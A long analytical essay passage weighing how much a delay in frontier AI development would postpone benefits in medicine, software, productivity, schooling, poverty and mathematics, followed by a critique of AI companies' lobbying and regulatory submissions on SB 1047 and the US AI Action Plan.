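Amodei wrote that the company suspected "a new gene editing mechanism". The evidence doesn't yet support that, because the researchers have not worked out what the system does and no journal has peer-reviewed the paper. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary. Scientists also knew CRISPR only as an odd repeated DNA sequence for the first few decades after its discovery.

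Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then told CNN that his group had already made "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says Claude located by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

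Anthropic denies this. It says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Both sides could be telling the truth, since two groups searching similar public data might well find the same repeat. That would support Amodei's view that many discoveries can be made from data people already have. If Claude did learn from Mestre's drafts, the case is much weaker evidence of what AI can discover by itself.

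The dispute over credit matters less for the question of delay. Mestre had recently finished his doctorate and had a draft manuscript, so other biologists would probably have learned of the enzymes fairly soon without Anthropic's agents. Delaying the newest model by a year might have postponed this finding by only a few months, or not at all. But Mestre had worked with Anthropic's models for three years, so his own work also had some help from general AI. Whoever found the system first, someone still has to run experiments to discover what it does.

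### Do very effective drugs pass quickly?

In reply to worries about slow trials, Amodei points to the COVID vaccines, which worked very well and took nine months.

The vaccines did work well, but they also had other advantages. In an epidemic, people fall ill quickly, so trials collect cases sooner. If 3 percent of unvaccinated people catch a disease each year, a placebo group of 20,000 will have 150 cases in three months. If only one person in 1,000 catches it each year, the same group will take seven and a half years to reach 150. A trial of a very effective vaccine needs fewer cases, but they still take 30 times as long to accumulate at the lower rate. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew the results, and companies overlapped stages that they would normally run one after another.

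Designing the vaccines took almost none of the nine months. Moderna settled on its design within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. A better AI model in early 2020 could hardly have brought that vaccine forward, but different testing rules might have. The quick decision in the United States was an emergency authorisation. The first vaccine did not receive full approval until August 2021, although millions of people had already benefited by then.

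When a drug has a strong effect, a trial needs far fewer patients to show that it works, but the other parts of the trial shrink little. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is a useful example because its effect is large and shows within weeks. If 70 percent of patients got clear or almost clear skin on the drug and 10 percent did on placebo, about a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that the drug works. But Takeda's main results come from nearly 3,000 patients, some of whom it followed for a year. The company also had to compare the pill with an existing drug and look for rarer harms, since people with psoriasis may take it for decades.

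Regulators can relax these requirements for a disease that kills quickly. If most patients with an aggressive cancer die within a year and a new drug keeps nearly all of them alive, doctors will see the benefit within months, and few would insist on ruling out a rare side effect first. Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and that the FDA has faster routes for such drugs. So Amodei's argument is good for cures of diseases that kill quickly. It is weakest for two items on his list, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling the human lifespan, because researchers must wait to see whether healthy people get sick or die.

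He also replies that AI could develop animal tests, cell tests or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people, so that fewer trials are needed. Teslo answers that AI can't learn this from mice and laboratory dishes alone, because it needs a great deal of data from human patients, which comes from early trials. If she is right, people would have to run many more trials before AI could reduce the need for them.

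### General models or specialised tools?

Most proposals to slow AI down concern general frontier models, but most of the medical results so far came from specialised tools and methods. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, Insilico found rentosertib with its own drug-discovery software, and Nimbus relied heavily on physics-based methods. Isomorphic Labs says its specialised design engine more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how drugs fit their targets, though according to The Pharma Letter, nobody outside the company has replicated these results.

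General models began to contribute in 2026, often by running the specialised tools. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put a designer's working knowledge into a single set of instructions and had Claude do the rest. Claude designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target and might be starting points for drugs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that it produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that 354 of its 1,320 designs worked, or 27 percent, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. The results are Anthropic's own and have not been peer reviewed, though two outside laboratories tested the proteins (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*).

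Claude supplied the labour and much of the expertise needed to use the protein-design programs here, but did not replace them. This could greatly help a small laboratory with no specialist. That help would remain available if AI development stopped at the present frontier, because the model that did this work already exists. A stronger model might choose better targets, where AI-designed drugs currently gain the least, but there is no trial evidence for this yet.

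A smaller example in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* shows how easy it is to overstate the time saved. Claude analysed a laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample in about 20 minutes. The Next Web notes that a chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour for the analysis. Claude looks more than 200 times as fast if its 20 minutes are compared with the four days between the first measurement and the laboratory's own report. Nearly all of the four days was waiting, and a laboratory could cut most of that without AI.

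Anthropic notes in the same post that most AI discoveries in recent months have come in areas where people can check the results quickly, such as mathematics. New drugs are among the discoveries that take longest to check.

The line between general and specialised AI may blur. Isomorphic now combines its simulations with AI agents that reason about biology. A rule that limited all large training runs might also affect its models, so a policy meant to slow AI without slowing medicine would have to exempt such tools explicitly.

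### Reforming trials instead

Governments could shorten trials without waiting for a better model. The table continues the example of the 12-year drug.

| | Trials and review take 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery takes 4 years | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| AI cuts discovery to 0.4 years | 8.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Halving the time for trials and review saves 4 years, slightly more than a tenfold speed-up in discovery would save. Such reform would also help drugs already in the pipeline that were developed without AI. AI also speeds up the whole path more when trials and review are shorter, by a factor of 1.8 if they take 4 years, compared with 1.4 if they take 8. So anyone who expects AI to make discovery very fast has an extra reason to want trial reform.

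It is uncertain whether reform could save that much. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only need to notify the regulator. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review the plan beforehand. Industry leaders told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast, but these interviews were informal. Starting Phase 1 earlier also probably saves months rather than years. The total saving would be larger if researchers needed several rounds of early trials to learn how a disease responds to treatment.

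Surrogate endpoints, early signs that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit, could save more time. A bone scan can show in months what would take years to learn by waiting for fractures. The FDA usually accepts surrogates for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumours. The study also estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Shorter trials might therefore lead to more new drugs, as well as earlier ones.

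But surrogates can mislead. Doctors once gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, until a 1989 trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Surrogates also take time to check properly. The one for osteoporosis took 12 years, longer than many drugs spend in trials. Teslo blames that delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could search for promising surrogates, but companies would first have to share their trial data.

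If a government slowdown delays stronger AI models by a year, a drug that needs them comes a year late at most. Cutting clinical trials by a year would make up for that delay and bring every other new drug forward. Since governments can both slow AI and shorten trials, patients would lose from a slowdown whatever faster models would add once trials were shorter.

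## Would faster AI bring productivity, schooling and poverty reduction sooner?

Software, tutoring and business advice don't need clinical trials, and people can start using a new model the day a company releases it. But diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to effective everyday use, can take far longer than inventing it.

Electricity is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. In a factory built for steam, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

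### Slow diffusion, and agents that might speed it up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to have large effects. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

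Even when adoption is slow, a delay in building a better model can delay its benefits. How long depends on how much of the preparation people can do with the models they already have. Suppose an insurer needs five years to clean up its records, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. If it can do all this with today's models, it will be ready in the fifth year whether the better model arrives in the second year or the third. But if the work can't start until the better model exists, a year's delay in the model delays the benefit by a year.

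The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents may be able to do much of the work of adoption themselves, whereas electric motors could not rearrange a factory. An agent could convert the insurer's old records, connect its software and answer its employees' questions. The podcaster Patel has argued that people blame slow diffusion for a problem caused by the models' missing abilities. An AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes. If he is right, low use today is a sign that companies need stronger models, and delaying those models would delay the benefits to them by nearly as long.

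In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes a related objection, that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is a break from earlier technologies. That is fair, but AI agents can't change a licensing law or accept legal responsibility for a decision, and a manager who doesn't trust them can refuse to use them.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good test of the two views because AI is already very good at it and programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

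Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions users can install). The economists also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

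Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that comes after the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this later work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how much this matters. Let *X* be the amount of code compared with the amount before AI, keep human effort the same, and give the two equal weight. Output compared with its old level is then

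(½ × *X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where the power of −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25. With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by about 24 percent. With unlimited code it rises by 26 percent. A better model that only wrote more code would add almost nothing from there, so a stronger model has to help with the later stages if users are to notice it.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Its results also give some support to faster development. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by 20 percent, so better tools did bring users more software, though the increase was much smaller than the increase in code.

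He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company, where AI had begun to do some of the later work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer, an increase of 109 percent. The researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI, which compares each developer before and after adoption with colleagues in the same months, is a smaller increase of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, the second not statistically significant.

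Reviewers then had twice as many requests to handle. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. This shift is the best evidence here that AI can clear the bottlenecks it creates. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not drop suddenly. But people also reviewed less carefully, leaving written comments on about 21 percent of requests, down from 39 percent. These figures do not include defects that take a long time to appear or the value of the new code to customers.

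A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) doesn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. Only 1 percent of the developers had never used AI in reviewing, but most still used it as an aid, for example to understand a change, and fewer than a quarter let it write review comments by itself. Interviews suggest that developers turned to AI review because they already had too much to read.

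The company's experience also shows how hard it is to attribute a gain to a stronger model. Three frontier models came out during the study, but He and colleagues could not separate their effects from the general rise in AI use. A made-up release date showed as large an effect as the real ones. They did find that developers gained more the longer they used the tools, from about 1.5 times their old output after three months to 2 times after nine. The models were also improving in those months, but part of the gain probably came from practice, which people can also get with a model that stays the same.

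### Profits and adoption across the economy

Most firms are much further behind. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. These are the firms' own judgements, and the effects could have grown at firms that already reported one without changing that share. Profit is also a poor measure of benefit, because a firm that passes its savings on to customers may report no profit from AI.

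The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI recently. The share that had rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take nearly five more years, though adoption often speeds up in the middle. The survey question doesn't measure results, so a bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre.

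On these figures, most American firms had not yet used the models that already existed. A one-year delay in the next model would matter little to firms that are simply slow to adopt, but a lot to firms waiting for something more reliable. There are probably some firms of each kind, and neither survey distinguishes between them.

### Tutors and advisers in poorer countries

The best-known trial of AI tutoring in a lower-income country took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024 (De Simone et al., *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, World Bank, 2025). The researchers offered randomly chosen secondary-school students a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions and suggested what to ask. On a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, students who received the offer scored 0.31 standard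 deviations higher than those who did not. In English alone the gain was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

That is a large gain for six weeks, but the other students received no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the additional hours, the computers and the teachers' help. The programme also didn't need the newest model, since it used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Most schools could not offer the other parts of the programme.

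An AI adviser did less well in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, describes a trial in which some of 640 small-business owners received a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to business performance. Performance improved by 15 percent or more for owners who had been doing well before the trial, but fell by roughly 8 to 10 percent for those who had been doing badly. A stronger model might give struggling owners better advice or detect when they are about to make a mistake, but it could not lend them money to act on good advice or bring more customers into a poor neighbourhood.

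Many of the poorest people can't use any AI model. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union. A phone and a cheap connection would help them more than another year of progress in frontier models. The cheap computing that Altman calls for would help schools pay for tutoring, but it doesn't require stronger models. Frontier work could still help with languages that have little written text, in which current models are weaker, but collecting more text and recordings in those languages might help just as much.

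Narrow AI tools can also reach many poor people. In 2025 the Indian government sent about 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive, which helps them decide what to plant and when. A slowdown in general frontier models would not have to affect the specialised weather models that produced these forecasts.

### Mathematics, where nothing stands in the way

A mathematician needs no factory or patients to test a proof, so a better model can produce a result almost at once. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August 2026. On 8 September it announced that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours to develop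 and another 17 to formalise and verify.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. The company had given it roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without such a check may contain errors, and the outside mathematicians it had consulted did not endorse the results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign in one of the withdrawn papers also undermined the other two. OpenAI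 revised 14 other papers.

There is stronger evidence for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had run the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

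Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the problem but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, and no journal had published a human-readable version of the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

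If only a stronger model could have found a proof, building that model sooner brings the proof sooner by the same amount of time, but it is hard to know which proofs those are. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) notes that human mathematicians were already closing in on Navier–Stokes, so the wait without OpenAI's model might have been short. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, also has a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says it is far from ready by Masullo's own account.

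The proofs are also not yet useful to anyone outside mathematics. A deeper understanding of Navier–Stokes could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings, but mathematicians told NPR that the 166-page manuscript had taught them very little so far. The Lean code also appears to contain a different proof from the written paper, according to a Cambridge team cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and had already worked out many of its consequences, so any practical benefit would come mostly from new methods in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says it is too early to tell whether these methods can be used elsewhere. AI may help to explain the proofs, and Alpöge expects others to simplify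 his a great deal. For now, people have to understand the results before they can use them, which takes much longer than the 88 hours the model needed.

### Ranking the benefits by pass-through

Nobody has measured how much sooner any of these benefits would arrive if AI were developed faster. The ranking below is a judgement, and it assumes a delay of roughly one year in frontier development.

| Benefit | Likely pass-through | Main reason |
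|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematical proofs | Close to 100 percent, except where people were about to succeed | A model can go from training to a result in days |
| 2. New medicines | High if a drug needs a stronger model; zero if it is already in trials | Trials start later if the molecule arrives later, unless it would have waited in a queue |
| 3. Software | Moderate | Better tools have increased releases, but human work holds back most of the gain |
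| 4. Productivity across the economy | Low to moderate | Most firms have yet to make good use of existing models |
| 5. Schooling | Low | An older model already helped students who had computers and teachers |
| 6. Poverty reduction | Lowest | Money, electricity and connections are scarcer than intelligence |

Even if only a small part of a delay at the frontier reaches people, the total loss can be serious. If a one-year delay postponed better schooling by only two weeks for 500 million children, they would lose about 19 million child-years of better schooling in total. The same reasoning also supports spending on connections and teachers, which could bring the benefit forward by far more than two weeks.

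A longer delay would also change the ranking. After ten years without a stronger model, many firms and schools would have got what they could from the existing models and would be waiting for a stronger one.

Productivity is the hardest to rank, because it depends on whether agents can take over the work of adoption. The first sign that they can would probably appear in software. If releases began to rise nearly as fast as commits, and people used the new programs, human review would no longer be holding back the gains, and both software and productivity would belong higher on the list.

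## Promised benefits in lobbying, regulatory submissions and testimony

A legislator considering a bill that might slow AI down needs to know how long it would delay the benefits. AI companies have written to governments often since 2024, and they usually mention great benefits, but they seldom say when these will come or how long a particular rule would delay them.

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2024) wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and reached different conclusions. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. They include one from Anthropic (2025), one that Lehane (2025) signed as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, and Google's *Response to the National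 Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's response. A year later OpenAI published its own programme, along with a short introduction titled *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

| Document | Benefit promised | Date for the benefit | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SB 1047, August 2024 | "Great promise", on the scale of the telephone or the internet | None | Leave frontier models to the federal government |
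| Anthropic on SB 1047, August 2024 | "Great promise for California's economy" | None | Cautious support for the amended bill |
| Anthropic on the Action Plan, March 2025 | Prosperity for all Americans; more productive government | Powerful AI perhaps by late 2026 or 2027 | Government testing, tighter chip exports, 50 gigawatts of power |
| Lehane for OpenAI on the Action Plan, March 2025 | Higher productivity, more freedom, better healthcare and science | "Over the next decade" for productivity | Relief from state laws, free use of copyrighted text, help with power and data centres |
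| Google on the Action Plan, March 2025 | Better healthcare, faster science, a stronger economy | None | Relief from state laws on frontier AI, more power, looser export rules |
| Meta on the Action Plan, March 2025, as quoted by Platformer | American dominance in AI | None quoted | No export controls on open models, free use of copyrighted text |
| OpenAI's industrial policy, April 2026 | Shared prosperity from superintelligence | None in the introduction | New social programmes, among many other ideas |

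The dates are of little use for checking the promises. OpenAI gave a period for its "significant increased productivity" but no amount, so a rise of either 2 percent or 50 percent could count as success. Anthropic gave a date for the arrival of the technology but not for any benefit from it.

### One bill, two letters

According to Anthropic, SB 1047 required developers of very large models to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Developers could choose the details, but they had to be honest with the public about the plan and their tests. Auditors would check compliance, and a company's liability for a disaster would depend partly on the quality of its protocol. The bill was ordinary regulation and did not limit the speed of research.

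Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bill, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Kwon said that risks such as biological weapons were a matter for federal agencies, and that national rules would also help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

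Wiener was nearly right. Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing the protocols, but his complaint was about which government should do it. A federal law with the same requirements would delay a new model just as long, so his objection can't be an argument about delayed benefits. The warning about engineers leaving California can't be one either. If a researcher moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses her taxes, but a new drug is delayed by at most the few weeks she spends moving.

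Kwon's objection to a "patchwork" of state laws is better. If many states required different tests, companies could spend far longer on compliance than under one federal law. But the objection is weaker when few states have passed such laws.

Amodei, writing for Anthropic to Governor Gavin Newsom, judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He still worried that the state could go to court before any harm had occurred, but he thought companies like his could comply without much trouble. He also thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. He gave no timeframe for AI's benefits in the letter, which he wrote about two months before publishing a long list of cures AI might bring.

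His view of the compliance burden deserves some weight, since the bill applied to his own company. He also had a possible commercial reason to support the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had policies similar to the required protocols, while some competitors did not and would have had more to change. But OpenAI had the same advantage and opposed the bill, and ThePrint reports that Google sent Wiener a letter of concern.

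Some opponents made more specific complaints. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, a Meta executive told Wiener in June 2024 that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He also said it placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, who let other people download and change their models. If he was right, that was a good reason to amend the bill whether or not AI would cure diseases.

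Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Andreessen had made a stronger claim in his manifesto the year before, that any slowdown in AI leads to deaths.

In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), technology trade groups called mass-casualty attacks using AI "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". The damage was also a prediction, since the bill was not yet law. If Newsom ignored harms because they had not happened yet, he would have to ignore the promised cures too, to be consistent.

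### Asking Washington to override the states

By March 2025 OpenAI wanted protection from state laws in general. Lehane proposed that AI companies share information about their models with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return they would get relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies that took part would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models; his example was SB 1047. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws.

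Lehane's scheme goes well beyond what Kwon asked for in 2024, when he argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states. It would exempt companies that joined from the state rules but impose no new federal rules on those that stayed out. The count of 781 bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because many bills never pass and the count covers anything to do with AI. It may well include bills on deepfakes and biased hiring, which Kwon had said states could properly handle.

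Google came closest to arguing from benefits. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm bad regulation does to innovation and scientific leadership. The complaint is fair in principle, because officials who are blamed for accidents but never for delays tend to be too cautious. It would support Google's request to override state laws on frontier models if those laws delayed something valuable by a known amount, but Google didn't identify such a law or the length of the delay. Google later accepted, in its paper *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology had shown the need for safeguards on the most advanced models.

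Google also asked that developers not be responsible when customers misuse their models, according to Platformer, and Lehane asked for liability protections for companies that joined his scheme. Zuckerberg later cited liability as a reason companies would be careful without a coordinated slowdown. That reason gets weaker if governments limit companies' liability.

Anthropic did not ask the White House to override state laws, though it expected larger and faster changes from AI than Google described.

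Congress also fought over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A moratorium that began that year would last until 2035, the year by which Altman promised everyone vast intellectual capacity and about eight years after Anthropic's date for powerful AI. States would be unable to respond during most of the change that the companies predict. A shorter moratorium, or one that ended when Congress passed its own rules, would address the patchwork of state laws without this problem.

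The finished plan, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, took a milder approach. It said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws". The passage defined neither term.

### How much of the argument is about China

Lehane's 15-page submission refers to China, its government or its ruling party more than 30 times and to healthcare twice, and it never mentions a disease. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and presented a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was small.

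Anthropic wrote that export controls would "slow adversarial development of powerful AI", and offered this as an advantage. But someone who cared mainly about cures would want Chinese AI research to go quickly too, since a laboratory in Shanghai might use AI to find a cure for pancreatic cancer. By Andreessen's reasoning, slowing that research would also lead to deaths. Anthropic can make the serious argument that an authoritarian state with powerful AI would be more dangerous than a late cure, but that argument is about rivals rather than AI's benefits.

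The companies also disagreed about what competition with China required:

- Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and to reduce the 1,700 advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without review.
- Google thought the existing export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.
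- Lehane wanted to keep advanced chips from China but sell more freely to nearly everyone else.
- Meta warned that export controls on open models would take the United States "out of that race", as Platformer reports.

Most of these positions suit the business of the company that took them. Google sells cloud services abroad, OpenAI wants customers in as many countries as possible, and Meta was giving its models away. Keeping chips from Chinese developers weakens Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic had no cloud business to protect. The companies may still be right about China, but if each cites the same threat to support the policy that suits it, legislators should look for evidence from someone with less at stake.

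The clearest example is copyright, where OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to train models on copyrighted works without getting permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's author, who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, dismissed as absurd the idea that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for licences. More than 400 people from the film industry told the White House that AI companies could simply negotiate licences, as other industries do.

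Google gave a better reason. It argued that AI that can read the scientific literature may find new hypotheses, and that the law should allow this. This tied a specific request to a specific benefit, and refusing the request might delay the benefit. But the argument supports a much narrower rule than the companies wanted. An exception for scientific papers would help a model look for drug targets, while adding novels and pop songs would help little.

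### Electricity and public money

All three companies whose submissions are public in full asked for much more electricity, and their requests were most alike on this subject. Anthropic expected that training one frontier model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by then. That is enough to train ten such models at once, though some of it would go to serving customers. Anthropic warned that without the power, American developers might move abroad or "postpone crucial R&D activities".

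In March 2025 Anthropic wanted frontier AI development to go faster, and 18 months later Amodei called for pacing it. He may have had good reasons to change his emphasis, and the two requests can be compatible, since a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, and more electric power would help it build that lead. But legislators who granted the power because of the promised benefits would have had no assurance that companies would use it to serve the public rather than to race.

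Lehane asked the government for help with financing as well as permits, including tax credits, loans, guarantees that the government would buy computing, and a National Transmission Highway Act modelled on the 1956 law that paid for the interstate highways. To support these requests, he repeated Altman's claim that the value of rising intelligence is "super-exponential", again without evidence.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that taxpayers should help pay. If AI will be enormously valuable, private investors have a strong reason to fund it, and Lehane wrote that "hundreds of billions of dollars in global funds" were waiting. His case for faster permits is stronger. He said a power line could take ten years or more to complete, and investors can't shorten that by spending more. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that more power would unlock the greatest national economic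 opportunity since electricity transformed industry.

Lehane gave one useful estimate of delay. A cloud service needs 12 to 18 months to pass the federal government's security review, while private companies take one to three months. He suggested changes that could give agencies new AI tools about a year earlier. For those agencies, the changes would make up for a one-year delay in frontier development, much as shorter clinical trials would for patients. They would work with existing models, so no one would have to build a stronger one sooner. Whether the changes are safe depends on what the longer review catches. Lehane said there was no clear evidence that the longer review protected government data any better.

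### The rules Anthropic wanted

Unlike the others, Anthropic used its forecast to argue that the government should quickly learn how to test powerful AI. It told the White House that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models, and to give officials secure computers and expert staff. If tests then showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, Anthropic wanted the government to require developers to test for those risks.

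A legislator could accept the whole forecast and reasonably prefer either Anthropic's conclusion or OpenAI's. If AI will soon be as capable as a Nobel Prize winner, that is a reason both to avoid laws that hold it back and to find out what it can do before it arrives. The size of the promised benefits doesn't settle which conclusion is right, so a legislator would have to compare the time the tests would take with the harm they might prevent.

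Anthropic's wording on dates also became firmer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote in one place that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and in another that it "will" arrive during a presidential term that ends in January 2029. In a separate post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had allowed that it might take much longer.

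AI improved between October 2024 and March 2025, so Anthropic had some reason to be more confident than Amodei had been in his essay. But no new evidence explains why the submission uses "could" and the post about it uses "expect". The difference is small and most likely due to careless editing. Still, an official who read only the post would have seen a more definite forecast than the one Amodei had published.

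The submission also uses a looser definition of powerful AI than the essay does. The AI only has to match Nobel Prize winners, not surpass them, and the list of its properties omits the millions of copies and their speed, although Anthropic still refers to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The change matters little to a government preparing to test for dangerous abilities, but much more for medicine, because Amodei's compressed century depends on many researchers working quickly in parallel. AI could meet the looser definition on time without cures arriving any sooner.

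America's AI Action Plan met some of Anthropic's requests. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company welcomed the plan's support for data centres and safety testing, and repeated its requests for transparency standards and strict export controls.

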